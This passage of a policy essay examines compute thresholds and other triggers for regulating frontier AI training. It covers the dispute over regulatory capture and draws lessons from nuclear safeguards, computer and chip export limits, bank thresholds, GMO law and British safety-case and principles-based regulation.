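This design is attractive for safety because governments would know about every large run and no developer could gain an advantage by skipping precautions. Belfield responds to the worry about power by arguing that cost is concentrating frontier training anyway. He expected runs to cost billions and then tens of billions of dollars, more than any start-up or university could raise, so the realistic alternatives to a joint project were ones led by big technology companies or single states. He thinks a joint project could be more legitimate and less prone to misuse than either. Several governments would have to agree before anyone used the models for a partisan purpose, which is a stronger check than a chief executive faces.

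But the design also removes checks. Once the central project had absorbed the remaining ones, no independent developer would have comparable models to detect a hidden loyalty or resist a takeover. If one member state hosted the machines, its government might seize them in a crisis. Davidson and colleagues advise governments to avoid centralising development unless other risks make it necessary, and to protect any central project against coups from the start. The chip rules pose a milder version of the same danger, because a government that decides who may buy chips can withhold them from a company it dislikes.

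Belfield's plan also depends on the market concentration that antimonopoly lawyers want to reduce. He points out that many steps in the AI supply chain have only one to three companies, while each item controlled by the Nuclear Suppliers Group, an export-control body, has between 6 and 59 manufacturers. With so few suppliers, a regulator can trace nearly every advanced chip. If Narechania and Sitaraman's remedies brought 20 new chip makers into the market, prices would fall and tracing would become much harder.

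He acknowledges that these scenarios would be "much less motivating" if algorithms improved significantly. Anthropic disclosed that it trained most of its 2026 models with less than 10^26 FLOP, which suggests that algorithms have improved. If so, a monopoly on large runs would still concentrate power in whoever held it, but it would prevent fewer dangerous models from appearing elsewhere. That weakens the safety case for the joint project more than it weakens the case for less burdensome measures such as notifying the regulator.

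### The dispute over regulatory capture

In Washington, the argument about power has mostly been about regulatory capture, in which an industry's leading companies shape the rules to suit themselves. The main person alleging capture is David Sacks, a venture capitalist who served as President Trump's AI adviser. As an investor, he has an interest in keeping young companies' costs down.

In October 2025 David Sacks, Trump's AI advisor, accused Anthropic of a "sophisticated regulatory capture strategy based on fear-mongering" and blamed it for the states' new AI laws, according to The Decoder's *Trump's AI advisor accuses Anthropic of "regulatory capture"*. Jack Clark of Anthropic called the attack "perplexing" and said the company agreed with the administration in many areas. In August 2026 Sacks accused Anthropic's Dario Amodei of wanting a "DMV for AI", a reference to the state offices that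 license American drivers. Kahn (2026), in *David Sacks says Anthropic's Dario Amodei wants a 'DMV for AI'*, replied that plenty of industries thrive despite safety regulation.

Sacks criticised the compute threshold in a post on 17 October 2026, after Anthropic's draft bill had leaked. The post appears in 24/7 Wall St.'s *Anthropic's AI Safety Bill Reaches Beyond Big Tech, Sacks Warns* (2026). He said some of the bill's ideas could be reasonable for true frontier companies, but warned that, as written, its threshold of 10^25 FLOP would "eventually sweep in most of Silicon Valley". EconoTimes' *David Sacks Warns Proposed 10²⁵-FLOPs AI Threshold Could Raise Costs* (2026) reports his argument on 30 November that smaller developers would bear costs that richer laboratories could absorb. The article puts the leading models at about 10^27 FLOP, a hundred times the proposed threshold.

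He is right about the trend. If the price of computing keeps falling at the rate given earlier, 10^25 operations will cost about $260,000 by 2034, which many start-ups could pay. Fixed costs also favour large companies. If complying costs $5 million a year, a company with $500 million in revenue spends 1 per cent of it on compliance, and one with $50 billion spends 0.01 per cent.

The first reply is that compute alone wouldn't bring a company under the law. The framework Anthropic published in June 2026 would cover only developers that also have annual AI revenue above $500 million or an annual AI research budget above $1 billion (Baker Botts, *Anthropic Proposes Its Own AI Safety Bill*, 2026). A start-up with $50 million in revenue and a research budget of $100 million would have no duties, however large its model. If its revenue doubled every year, it would pass the revenue threshold after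 a little over three years, and by then it could probably afford a compliance department.

So "most of Silicon Valley" is an exaggeration as long as the floors keep their real value. Inflation could erode them. At 3 per cent a year, $500 million would be worth about $370 million in today's money after ten years. Congress could prevent this by tying the floors to a price index. As computing gets cheaper, who is covered will also depend more on the floors and less on the compute threshold.

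Anthropic's other reply comes from co-founder Sam McCandlish, who claims that a threshold of 10^25 would burden the company more than most developers. According to IT之家, he believes that Anthropic trains more efficiently than its rivals, though he hasn't seen their figures, and that more of its models would therefore fall between the old and new thresholds. Anthropic is preparing to sell shares, so he has a stake in how people judge the proposal.

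Even if McCandlish is right, he is counting models, while Sacks is talking about cost relative to a company's resources. Anthropic could have more covered models than anyone else and still find the rules easier to afford than a developer just above the revenue floor would. McCandlish's disclosure is stronger evidence against Sacks's claim about the frontier, because if some of the models that advanced the frontier used well under 10^26 FLOP, 10^25 isn't a hundred times below all of them.

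Other critics think the bill's omissions serve Anthropic's interests. The bill would override certain state laws, including some of California's, and a single federal standard would suit any company that sells nationwide. thezvi, who wants stricter regulation, argues that the hurdles officials would have to clear to block a model look like a choice to put Anthropic's business first. Anthony Cimino, who leads the company's federal lobbying, replies that any override should be narrow and that the power to halt a model needs protection against abuse. He also says Anthropic is still looking for ways to stop developers from shopping around for lenient evaluators.

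According to CNA, Charlie Bullock of the Institute for Law & AI, a think tank, called the draft "pretty reasonable" but weaker than the FRONTIER Act, which is already before the House. His assessment fits an attempt to keep the stronger bill from passing better than it fits a plan to overburden small rivals with regulation, since a company with that plan would presumably have backed the stronger bill.

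## What have regimes built on a defined object shown?

Sacks and Anthropic disagree about whom a fixed threshold will cover in ten years. Regulators of nuclear material, computer exports, banks and genetically modified crops have each worked with a defined object long enough to show how such a definition holds up over time.

### Eight kilograms of plutonium

The International Atomic Energy Agency (IAEA) checks that countries without nuclear weapons don't divert material from reactors and laboratories into bombs. The regulated object is the nuclear material, which serves as a proxy for the ability to build a weapon. The proxy is unusually good because nobody can build a nuclear weapon without plutonium or enriched uranium, and both are hard to make.

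The IAEA plans its inspections around a unit called the significant quantity. This is 8 kg of plutonium, or 25 kg of uranium-235 (the isotope that sustains a chain reaction) in highly enriched uranium (at least 20 per cent uranium-235). The agency defines the unit as the approximate amount for which "the possibility of manufacturing a nuclear explosive device cannot be excluded", allowing for material lost in processing. Moore (2025), in *The IAEA's "Significant Quantity"*, corrects the common belief that it is the least material a bomb needs.

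The significant quantity, 8 kg for plutonium, helps determine how often inspectors visit. Visits should be frequent enough that a state can't divert that much between them. A plant that produces 2 kg of plutonium a month would take four months to accumulate 8 kg. The US Department of Energy makes different assumptions about the adversary and uses 4 kg, which the same plant would accumulate in two months. Unlike a compute threshold, the significant quantity doesn't determine who is covered, since safeguards also apply to smaller amounts.

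Moore points out that if the IAEA adopted the American figure, it would have to inspect about twice as often. The agency is chronically short of money, so its member states treat the figure as a political question. The uranium figures have not changed since the agency's first safeguards glossary in 1980, partly because changing them would be expensive.

The 20 per cent line also makes the IAEA's significant quantity change abruptly for almost identical material. At exactly 20 per cent enrichment, a significant quantity is 25 kg of uranium-235, or 125 kg of uranium. Below the line it is 75 kg of uranium-235, which at 19.75 per cent is about 380 kg of uranium. Several developers of advanced reactors have chosen fuel just under 20 per cent for ordinary engineering and licensing reasons. Edwin Lyman of the Union of Concerned Scientists has questioned how safe such fuel is from misuse.

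The IAEA's worst failure involved material and equipment it wasn't counting. Iraq had joined the Non-Proliferation Treaty, and inspectors regularly checked its declared material at Tuwaitha, near Baghdad. After the 1991 Gulf War, inspectors with much wider powers from the UN Security Council found a large secret enrichment programme. It included electromagnetic separation, a method the United States had used in the Second World War and then abandoned. Some of the research had taken place at Tuwaitha, in buildings the earlier inspectors hadn't visited.

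In May 1997 the IAEA's board approved the Model Additional Protocol in response. A state that accepts it must also declare its uranium mines, its factories that make enrichment equipment, and fuel-cycle research that uses no nuclear material. Inspectors can visit more places at short notice and take dust samples, which can reveal undeclared enrichment. The protocol kept the 8 kg figure but gave the agency more information and access. In the introduction to its latest glossary, IAEA (2022) describes a greater emphasis since 2001 on considering the "State as a whole". But the protocol binds only states that accept it, and Iran stopped applying it in 2021.

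Much like the IAEA before 1991, a regulator that only checked the FLOP counts in developers' own filings could confirm every figure and still miss an undeclared training run.

### Computers measured in MTOPS

Fast computers help engineers design warheads, submarines and aircraft, so the United States requires a licence to export them to certain countries. For more than a decade it measured their speed in millions of theoretical operations per second, or MTOPS. In 2006 it switched to weighted teraflops. These are some of the limits for countries such as China and Russia:

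| From | Licence needed above |
|---|---|
| January 1996 | 7,000 MTOPS for civilian users; 2,000 for military users |
| August 2000 | 28,000 MTOPS |
| January 2002 | 190,000 MTOPS |
| April 2006 | 0.75 weighted teraflops |
| September 2016 | 12.5 weighted teraflops |
| March 2023 | 70 weighted teraflops |

The Government Accountability Office (GAO), which audits federal agencies for Congress, examined the limits repeatedly. According to GAO's *Export Controls* (2002), the president had revised them seven times since 1993 and raised them nearly a thousandfold in eight years. At that rate, they doubled about every ten months.

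Officials set the limits by what they expected to be on general sale. An earlier report, GAO's *Export Controls* (2000), explains how they chose 28,000 MTOPS. They expected eight-processor computers with a speed of 26,000 MTOPS to be widely available by early 2001, thought that nobody could control exports of such common machines, and put the limit slightly higher. This was a judgement about what the government could enforce, and it did not address whether a 27,000-MTOPS computer would help someone design a warhead.

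A 1998 law required the president to justify each change to the limit on computer performance by reporting on foreign supply, all potential military uses at the new level, and the effect on national security. GAO found that the August 2000 report covered only 22 of the 172 known military uses that ran on computers up to the new limit. Engineers had run 47 of the 172 on machines between 20,000 MTOPS, the previous civilian limit, and 28,000 MTOPS. GAO also could not assess the case for the 1999 increase, because neither law nor regulation defined "widely available" or "uncontrollable", the terms the administration used to justify it.

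The limit applied to individual machines, so buyers could also get round it by clustering, or linking many ordinary computers to work on one problem. By 2000, engineers had used readily available parts to build clusters that reached about 70,000 MTOPS, two and a half times the limit, and GAO called the controls ineffective. MTOPS was a poor measure even of single machines, since it depended heavily on a processor's clock rate and ignored how quickly the machine could fetch data from memory. In 1997, a group of officials, academics and industry representatives found that actual performance could differ from the calculated figure by a factor of two.

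The controls may still have been useful. Officials at Los Alamos, the nuclear weapons laboratory, told GAO that a cluster of linked computers was harder to operate than to build. A Defense Department analysis in October 2001 concluded that a cluster did not match a stand-alone machine, although the State Department still cited clustering as the reason control no longer worked. GAO thought that raising the limit would let countries of concern buy machines they had struggled to build.

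The January 2002 increase shows how much the government relied on the companies it regulated. It began with a letter from an industry coalition. Officials then told Congress that ten named companies would be selling servers near the new limit of 190,000 MTOPS early that year. GAO asked all ten, and by May only Unisys was making one. The Commerce Department had not done its own formal study of foreign supply. Its officials said this was because industry had made its case informally.

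### The replacement formula

Commerce eventually convened experts, who agreed to drop MTOPS. The change appears in the Bureau of Industry and Security's *Implementation of New Formula for Calculating Computer Performance* (2006), a rule from the Commerce office that administers export controls. The new measure, Adjusted Peak Performance, counts only high-precision arithmetic and gives more weight to vector processors, which apply one instruction to a whole list of numbers at once. In simplified form,

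APP = 0.9 × V + 0.3 × S

where V is the speed of the vector processors in teraflops (trillions of FLOP a second) and S is the speed of the others. A vector machine that performs one teraflop scores 0.9 and needs a licence under the limit of 0.75. An ordinary cluster that performs two teraflops scores 0.6 and doesn't. The bureau wanted this result because vector machines were more useful for weapons work and harder to buy elsewhere.

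So the government improved the proxy by asking which computers threatened the protected good. People had been suggesting alternatives since 1999, but the new formula didn't take effect until April 2006. The members of the Wassenaar Arrangement, a group of states that coordinate export controls, had to agree to it first.

Even with a better formula, officials still had to choose the threshold. GAO's *President's Justification of the High Performance Computer Control Threshold* (2006) could not determine why they chose 0.75, because they hadn't documented the steps. At that threshold, 28 of the 29 computers licensed with extensive conditions since 2002 would no longer need a licence. Defense replied that fully assessing every military use was impractical because the uses were so varied and change was so fast. That is probably true, but Congress had required the assessment before the limit could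 be raised.

Officials also had to find every place where the old figures appeared. According to the 2006 rule, a 500 MTOPS limit had been "repeatedly overlooked" while others rose. The same could easily happen to the 10^26 figure, which now appears in several states' laws.

The limit has kept rising since. The Bureau of Industry and Security's *Wassenaar Arrangement 2015 Plenary Agreements Implementation* (2016) raised it from 8 to 12.5 weighted teraflops, and the bureau's *Implementation of 2021 Wassenaar Arrangement Decisions* (2023) raised it from 29 to 70. The 2023 increase was meant to leave room for a few years' growth, and took 15 months to go from international agreement to American law. The bureau expected it to have no effect on the number of licence applications, since it only kept pace with the technology. In practice the limit had become relative to the market, like the AI thresholds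 that would rise with the largest training run. But a computer just below 70 weighted teraflops is about 93 times as fast as the 2006 limit allowed, and it can do all the weapons calculations that the old limit was supposed to impede.

### Chips designed to fit the rule

On 7 October 2022 the bureau restricted exports of advanced AI chips to China, mainly to slow the development of military AI. The rule covered chips that met two conditions. A chip's speed in trillions of operations per second, multiplied by the bit length of the numbers it handled, had to be at least 4,800, and the chip had to exchange data with other chips at 600 gigabytes a second or more.

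Nvidia's A100 met both conditions. It could perform 624 trillion operations a second on 8-bit numbers, which gives 4,992 when multiplied by the bit length, and it exchanged data at 600 gigabytes a second. Within weeks Nvidia was offering Chinese customers the A800, which calculated just as fast but exchanged data at 400 gigabytes a second. It followed with the H800, a similar version of the faster H100, and both new chips were legal. DeepSeek later reported that it had trained its V3 model on 2,048 H800s.

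The Bureau of Industry and Security closed this gap a year later. Its *Implementation of Additional Export Controls* (2023) explains that chips below the old limits were still useful for training advanced AI with military applications. The new rule controls chips based on their total processing performance, a more carefully defined version of the 4,800 figure, and their performance density, which is total processing performance divided by the chip's area in square millimetres. The rule also covers slower chips if they are dense enough, because otherwise a buyer could replace one large chip with several small ones.

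| Total processing performance | Performance density | Result for data-centre chips |
|---|---|---|
| 4,800 or more | Any | Strictest controls |
| 1,600 or more | 5.92 or more | Strictest controls |
| 2,400 to just under 4,800 | 1.6 to just under 5.92 | Licence, or notice to the bureau |
| 1,600 or more | 3.2 to just under 5.92 | Licence, or notice to the bureau |

Nvidia designed another chip, the H20, with a total processing performance of 2,368, just below the table's 2,400 threshold. The chip was also large for its speed, with a density of about 2.9, so it fell outside every row of the table. The bureau's formula doesn't measure how quickly a chip reads its memory, which matters a great deal when a trained model answers questions, and the H20 read its memory faster than the H100. In April 2025 the government told Nvidia that it needed a licence for the H20. By July the government had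 told Nvidia that it would grant the licences.

Public comments on the 2022 rule anticipated the arguments over counting FLOP. One commenter complained that the rule never defined "operations" and that the industry had no consistent meaning for the word. The bureau agreed that the calculation was ambiguous and rewrote it. Another commenter thought only a few specialists could understand the rule, so smaller firms would either break it unknowingly or stop lawful exports to be safe. The bureau disagreed but simplified the text.

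It also defended its speed, arguing that Chinese buyers would have used six months' notice to stockpile equipment. A lower compute threshold that took effect a year after a legislature passed it would give developers a similar incentive to bring their training runs forward.

The 2023 rule defines the chips it covers by intended use as well as by numbers. It exempts chips with a total below 4,800 if their makers neither designed nor marketed them for data centres, which spares many graphics cards for video games. But this gives makers some control over how the law classifies their products.

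### From $50 billion to $250 billion

After the financial crisis, Congress passed the Dodd–Frank Act of 2010, which required the Federal Reserve to apply stricter standards to bank holding companies with at least $50 billion in assets. These standards included stress tests, larger reserves of easily sold assets, and plans for an orderly failure. The law used total assets as a proxy for the damage that a bank's failure would do to everyone else. Total assets are easy to read from a balance sheet, but they don't show what a bank has invested in or how quickly its depositors might withdraw their money.

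Some banks bunched just below the thresholds. Staying small meant giving up profitable growth, so in *Watch What They Do, Not What They Say* (2023), the economists Adrien Alvero, Sakai Ando and Kairong Xiao used the amount of bunching to estimate what banks would pay to avoid the rules. The estimated cost was substantial but much lower than the banks' own estimates. In 2018, Christa Bouwman, Shuting Hu and Shane Johnson had also found that banks behaved differently near the $10 billion and $50 billion thresholds. An AI regulator could run the same check on training compute. A cluster of models reported at 9 × 10^25 FLOP would suggest that developers were avoiding a 10^26 threshold, and would give some idea of what the duties cost them.

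A bank could also leave the stricter regime by changing its legal form. Zions, a Utah bank with about $66 billion in assets, merged its holding company into the bank in 2018, and federal regulators agreed to release it.

By then many people thought the $50 billion threshold covered too many ordinary regional banks. Since the number was in the statute, changing it took an act of Congress. In May 2018 Congress raised it to $250 billion but let the Federal Reserve keep stricter standards for banks with $100 billion or more. The Federal Reserve used this power lightly. Its 2019 rules sorted banks by size and a few other risk indicators, and put most of those between $100 billion and $250 billion in the least demanding category.

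Silicon Valley Bank grew from $71 billion in assets at the end of 2019 to $211 billion two years later. It held many long-term bonds, which lost value as interest rates rose, and about 94 per cent of its deposits exceeded the limit for government insurance. On 9 March 2023 depositors withdrew more than $40 billion. They were expected to withdraw another $100 billion the next day, when regulators closed the bank. The bank had about $209 billion in assets at the end of 2022, well below the new threshold, yet the government judged the danger to other banks serious enough to protect all its depositors.

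Michael Barr, the Federal Reserve's vice chair for supervision, led its review of Silicon Valley Bank's failure, published in April 2023. He blamed the bank's managers first, but also concluded that the 2019 rules and less assertive supervision had contributed. The review estimated that under the earlier rules the bank would have been about 9 per cent short of the liquid assets it needed in December 2022 and 17 per cent short in February 2023, so it would have had to act sooner. Because of phase-in periods, the bank would not have faced its first full stress test until 2024, even though it had tripled in size in two years.

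Barr's predecessor, Randal Quarles, had overseen the 2019 changes and disputed that they were to blame. The review gives him some support. When Silicon Valley Bank failed, it had 31 open supervisory findings, about three times as many as similar banks, and supervisors had not forced it to fix the problems. A lower threshold would have imposed better duties earlier, but supervisors would still have had to act on the dangers they already knew about.

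Two other banks that failed that spring, Signature and First Republic, also had between $100 billion and $250 billion in assets. Neither had a holding company, so the Dodd–Frank threshold for holding companies would not have covered either, even at $50 billion.

### Crops defined by technique

A 2001 European directive defines a genetically modified organism by how it was made. The definition covers any non-human organism whose genetic material has been altered in a way that doesn't occur naturally through mating or recombination. The directive uses the technique as a proxy for possible risks to health and the environment. It exempts older kinds of mutagenesis, in which breeders expose seeds to radiation or chemicals and keep any useful mutants.

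Gene editing, which lets a breeder change a chosen spot in a plant's DNA, became practical about a decade later, and it was unclear whether the exemption covered it. On 25 July 2018 the EU's Court of Justice ruled that it didn't, because the legislature had meant to exempt only techniques with a long safety record. The judges relied on the directive's purpose and the precautionary principle, so the protected good determined what the defined object covered.

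The ruling produced some odd results. A breeder who uses radiation to cause thousands of random mutations in a wheat plant avoids the directive, but one who makes a single deliberate change has to seek authorisation, even if the change could have arisen by chance. Enforcement is also difficult, because a laboratory often can't tell from the finished plant whether a small mutation came from editing or occurred naturally.

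Canada starts from the plant. A plant needs a safety assessment before release if it has a trait that is new to the species in Canada and could affect the environment, however the breeder produced it. The two laws can therefore give opposite answers:

| Plant | EU directive after the 2018 ruling | Canada's novel-trait rule |
|---|---|---|
| Canola made tolerant of a herbicide by chemical mutation | Exempt | Covered if the trait is new and could affect the environment |
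| Wheat edited to have a harmless mutation that farmers already grow | Covered | Exempt |
| Maize with a bacterial gene that kills insects | Covered | Covered if the trait is new and could affect the environment |

Canada's trigger follows the risk more closely and has worked better for gene editing. It is also less certain, because breeders must judge for themselves whether a trait is new enough and might cause harm. The Canadian Food Inspection Agency published new guidance on this in 2023 and advises breeders in doubtful cases.

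Changing the European definition has been slow. In July 2023 the European Commission proposed to treat edited plants much like conventional ones if they differed from the parent plant by no more than 20 genetic changes of specified kinds. The European Parliament and the member states reached a provisional agreement in December 2025, more than seven years after the ruling. Herbicide-tolerant plants would not qualify for the lighter treatment, so the reform would classify plants by technique, number of genetic changes and trait.

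Canada's approach would be harder to use in a law on AI training. A breeder can grow a new plant in a sealed greenhouse and examine its traits before release, but someone may steal a model, or it may escape, before its developer finishes testing it.

### Compute compared with the older objects

In all four fields, people who wanted to avoid the law learned exactly where the line was, and some changed their product or company just enough to fall on the other side. Officials usually moved the line after industry asked for relief or something went wrong. They raised the computer limits and the bank threshold. The clearest case of rapid tightening is the 2023 chip rule, which came from an agency with legal authority to act before taking comments.

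Slow tightening matters more for AI, because a compute threshold has to fall to keep covering the same abilities. A given mass of plutonium is about as useful to a bomb-maker now as it was in 1980, apart from improvements in weapon design. The lists of chemicals in the Chemical Weapons Convention also depend on properties that don't change. But the compute needed for a given AI capability may fall threefold every year. If the plutonium needed for a bomb fell that fast, the amount would drop from 8 kg to about 300 grams in three years, and the IAEA would need to inspect 27 times as often.

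Inspectors can also weigh plutonium, and if a state removes 8 kg from a store, the store is 8 kg lighter. Training compute is an amount of past activity, and once a run ends, the evidence of it is mainly logs, bills and the model itself. A thief who copies the model takes everything the compute produced without reducing anyone's inventory. The copy also does not show how much computation went into it, just as an edited plant may not show how the breeder made it.

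Computer export limits are a closer precedent, but they had one advantage over limits on AI training compute. A weapons calculation that needed 20,000 MTOPS in 1998 needed roughly the same a few years later, so GAO could use a 1998 list of military uses to criticise a decision made in 2000. A list matching dangerous AI abilities to the compute needed to train them would go out of date much faster.

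Chips are the part of AI training most like plutonium, because a regulator can count them. The IAEA's approach after 1991 suggests using that count as one source of information about a developer's work, alongside its staff, electricity use and research. But even with a perfect count, a regulator would have to keep revising its estimate of what models the chips could produce.

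## What have regimes built on protected goods shown?

Before 1974, British safety law specified what it covered about as precisely as American chip rules do now. Sirrs (2015), in *Accidents and Apathy*, counts nine acts and more than 500 regulations, each covering particular industries or hazards. Some chemical plants faced conflicting requirements, while hospitals and schools had none. About 8 million people, almost a third of the working population, had no statutory protection at work. Parliament tended to add a law after each disaster. In 1966, for example, a heap of coal mine waste slid onto the Welsh village of Aberfan and killed 144 people, and in 1969 Parliament passed an act on such heaps.

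Lord Robens was chairman of the National Coal Board when the tip collapsed. In 1970 the government asked him to lead a committee on safety at work, at a time when about 1,000 people a year were dying in workplace accidents. His committee reported in 1972 that apathy was the main cause of these accidents. It said detailed regulation made the apathy worse by encouraging employers and workers to treat safety as the government's business, and it recommended "a more effectively self-regulating system".

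The evidence for self-regulation was already mixed. Ministers had urged firms to set up safety committees voluntarily, but a 1964 survey found that the largest firms had fewer committees than in 1956. After the government threatened in 1966 to make committees compulsory, their number rose by 69 per cent in three years.

### "So far as is reasonably practicable"

Parliament passed the *Health and Safety at Work etc. Act 1974* two years after the report. It requires every employer to ensure the health, safety and welfare of its employees "so far as is reasonably practicable", and imposes a similar duty towards anyone else the work may put at risk. Being an employer is enough to trigger these duties. People who design or manufacture equipment for use at work must also do any research needed to find and reduce its risks. A safety duty on AI training would demand something similar, since developers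 would have to find out what is dangerous about a model while still developing it.

The phrase "reasonably practicable" came from older law. In a 1949 case about a miner who died when the wall of an underground roadway collapsed, the Court of Appeal held that an employer may omit a precaution only if its cost is grossly disproportionate to the risk. This is stricter than the American barge formula, under which a company may omit a precaution that costs slightly more than the harm it would prevent. In the same notation, a British employer may omit it only if

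B > k × P × L

where k is greater than 1, though the courts have never fixed its value. In the earlier example, better isolation of a developer's test machines would prevent $5 million of expected harm. If it cost $12 million, the barge formula would excuse a developer that went without it. A British court that set k at three would not, because $12 million is less than $15 million.

Section 40 of the *Health and Safety at Work etc. Act 1974* also requires an accused employer to prove that doing more was not reasonably practicable. The minister's reason, recorded in the parliamentary debates (Hansard, 1975), was that a defendant who had obeyed the Act would already have considered what was practicable. According to CMS's *Health and Safety at Work Act 1974 and the reverse burden*, lower courts disagreed about this burden until the Court of Appeal upheld it in 2002, 28 years after the Act was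 passed.

Prosecutors can act before anyone is injured. In 1993 the Court of Appeal upheld the Science Museum's conviction over legionella bacteria in its cooling system without proof that anyone had breathed them in, because exposing the public to a possible danger was enough to convict.

Most employers learned what the duty meant from inspectors and guidance. The Factory Inspectorate, founded in 1833, had long preferred persuasion to prosecution. Its chief inspector argued in 1970 that rigid enforcement would stop firms from coming to it for advice. The Act backed that advice by giving inspectors powers to enter workplaces, order improvements and stop dangerous work. It also required most employers to write a safety policy. History of OSH's *Reflections on Robens* recounts that the new regulator, the Health and Safety Executive (HSE), at first refused to supply a template because it thought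 the value lay in working out the policy. The HSE later produced guidance, mainly for small firms, which had less time to work out their own.

This system depends on inspectors visiting workplaces. Personnel Today reported a study by the union Unison and the Centre for Corporate Accountability, which found that HSE inspections had fallen by 41 per cent in five years and that inspectors had not investigated 80 per cent of reported major injuries. Both groups were campaigning for tougher enforcement, but the figures illustrate how a general duty can weaken when enforcement declines, even if its wording stays the same.

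### Did the Act save lives?

Accidents killed 495 workers in 1981 (HSE, *Work-related fatal injuries in Great Britain, 2025*, 2025). The provisional figure for 2025/26 is 126 (HSE, *Work-related fatal injuries in Great Britain*, 2026). The death rate per 100,000 workers is a better measure because the workforce has grown. Spence calculates that it fell by 88 per cent between 1974 and 2019/20, or 4.8 per cent a year (*What difference did Robens make?*, 2022).

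But deaths were falling before the Act, by about 3.5 per cent a year between 1961 and 1970. If that trend had continued for 45 years, the rate would have fallen by about 80 per cent anyway. The rate also fell in France, by 4.4 per cent a year, and in Spain, by 4.5 per cent. Spence, a former chief statistician at HSE, assumes that neither country had a regime like Britain's, though he didn't examine their laws.

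The evidence is better for non-fatal injuries. These rose by 1.2 per cent a year in the 1960s, then fell by 4 per cent a year from 1986/87 to 2019/20. The comparable French rate fell by 2.4 per cent a year, though Germany's fell slightly faster than Britain's. Much of the British improvement came from people moving out of mines and factories into offices and shops. HSE attributes about half the fall in injury rates between 1986 and 2004 to changes in the mix of jobs, and Spence puts the share at about 60 per cent over nearly the same period. He credits the Act with part of the fall in accidents, which seems fair, though nobody can say how large that part is.

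He draws no such conclusion about illness because he lacks comparable data. HSE estimates that past exposure to dust and chemicals at work still causes about 13,000 deaths a year. An inspector can investigate a fall from scaffolding the next morning, whereas asbestos may take decades to kill. Under a general duty, employers and regulators therefore get little feedback on such slow harm.

### Piper Alpha

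On 6 July 1988 gas exploded on Piper Alpha, an oil platform in the North Sea, and the disaster killed 167 men. Lord Cullen, the Scottish judge who led the inquiry, concluded that the night shift had probably started a pump without knowing that the day shift had removed its safety valve for maintenance. The accident alone raised the national death rate for employees from 1.7 to 2.4 per 100,000 that year.

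The general duty already applied offshore. Occidental, which ran the platform, had pleaded guilty a few months earlier to breaching the 1974 Act over a worker's death there. Department of Energy inspectors had visited in June 1988, but Cullen found that their inspections were too superficial to test whether the platform was safe. The department was also responsible for promoting oil production, which gave it a reason not to inspect too closely.

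Cullen's 1990 report made 106 recommendations, and the government accepted them all. Responsibility for offshore safety moved to HSE, and each operator had to submit a safety case. The operator had to identify the hazards that could cause a major accident, show that it had controlled them, and provide a refuge where workers could survive until rescue. It chose most of the methods but could not run the platform until HSE accepted the case. Britain thus kept the general duty for rare disasters and also required approval in advance.

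No accident on a British platform has since killed nearly as many people, which is encouraging but weak evidence. If disasters of this size happened once every 25 years on average and nothing had changed, there would still be about a 22 per cent chance of having none in 38 years. Spence suggests instead tracking warning signs such as gas and oil leaks, which are numerous enough to reveal a trend.

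### Nimrod

Britain's armed forces also used safety cases, the kind of document that some researchers now propose for AI. On 2 September 2006, a Royal Air Force Nimrod caught fire over Afghanistan, killing all 14 people on board. Charles Haddon-Cave, who led the official inquiry, explained in a 2017 speech, *Zen and the Art of Safety Case Maintenance in the Post-Nimrod World*, that leaking fuel had ignited on an exposed hot pipe. A competent safety case should have identified that danger.

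BAE Systems and a Ministry of Defence team drew up a safety case for the RAF's Nimrod aircraft, with the defence company QinetiQ as independent adviser, according to Haddon-Cave (2009), in *The Nimrod Review*. It took four years to produce after new rules came in, and Haddon-Cave judged it "virtually worthless as a safety tool", as Risktec's *The folly of ‘paper safety’* reports. BAE Systems had left about 40 per cent of the hazards open and another 30 per cent unclassified. The people involved treated the analysis as paperwork because they assumed that an aircraft which had flown for 30 years was safe anyway, according to the passage that Aerossurance's *Loss of RAF Nimrod MR2 XV230 and the Haddon-Cave Review* reproduces.

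According to UK MAA's *5 years on from Haddon-Cave* (2014), the government accepted 80 of Haddon-Cave's 84 recommendations and created a Military Aviation Authority in April 2010. It rejected his proposal to rename safety cases "risk cases". The new name might have reminded authors to look for danger, but it would not have prevented them from deliberately overlooking it.

An AI developer could make the Nimrod team's mistake with less excuse. The team's evidence was thirty years of flying by the same type of aircraft, whereas one model's good safety record is weaker evidence about a successor with new abilities.

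### Principles for banks

The Financial Services Authority (FSA), which supervised British banks and other financial firms from 2001 to 2013, put 11 broad principles above its detailed rules. Two of these principles required firms to maintain adequate financial resources and treat their customers fairly. *Making a success of Principles-based regulation* (Black, Hopper and Band, 2007) describes the FSA's plan in 2007 to rely more on the principles and less on the rules.

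Firms learned what the principles meant from guidance, meetings with supervisors, and each other's penalties. In August 2004 traders at Citigroup sold about €11 billion of European government bonds in 18 seconds, then bought some back at lower prices. Without needing a rule about this particular strategy, the FSA found that Citigroup had failed to act with due care and to control its business properly, and made the bank pay nearly £14 million.

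Learning what a principle required could also be slow and expensive. British banks sold millions of customers payment protection insurance, which was meant to cover loan repayments if the borrower fell ill or lost a job, and many of the policies were unsuitable. The banks argued that a firm that had followed the detailed rules did not owe customers compensation for breaching a principle. The High Court rejected this in April 2011, years after most of the sales, and lenders eventually paid about £38 billion. The principles protected customers where the rules had not, but the banks had some reason to complain that they learned so late what the principles required.

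The regime failed more seriously at Northern Rock, a mortgage bank that borrowed most of its money from financial markets instead of savers. Those markets froze in August 2007. In September, when news broke that the bank needed emergency support, savers queued to withdraw their money in the first run on a British bank since the nineteenth century. The government nationalised it the following February.

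The duty to maintain adequate resources plainly covered the danger that Northern Rock would run out of cash, but the FSA hadn't pressed the bank to deal with it. In March 2008 the FSA's internal auditors reported that supervisors had allowed three years between full assessments of the bank and had given it no programme for reducing its risks. Even so, the failure doesn't show that detailed rules would have worked. Northern Rock met the capital rules, and weeks before the crisis the FSA had approved a new way of calculating its capital that let it plan a higher dividend. Those rules didn't measure the risk that it would run out of cash.

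Julia Black, a law professor at the London School of Economics, had analysed the approach before its reputation collapsed. Her paper *Forms and Paradoxes of Principles Based Regulation* (Black, 2008) identified seven paradoxes. One is that firms will ignore principles that nobody enforces, but if the regulator punishes every mistaken interpretation, they will demand detailed rules to protect themselves. Another is that principles are supposed to create trust between the regulator and firms, but also depend on it.

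Black (2010), in *The rise, fall and fate of principles based regulation*, wrote that the financial crisis had severely damaged the reputation of principles-based regulation, and that detailed rules had done little better. Hector Sants, chief executive of the Financial Services Authority (FSA), had conceded in 2009 that the approach doesn't work with people who have no principles. Yet the FSA's successor kept the principles, and in July 2023 it began to enforce another, which requires firms to deliver good outcomes for retail customers. British regulators seem to have concluded that they needed to supervise firms more closely, but they kept the general duties.

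### Monopoly on both sides of the Atlantic

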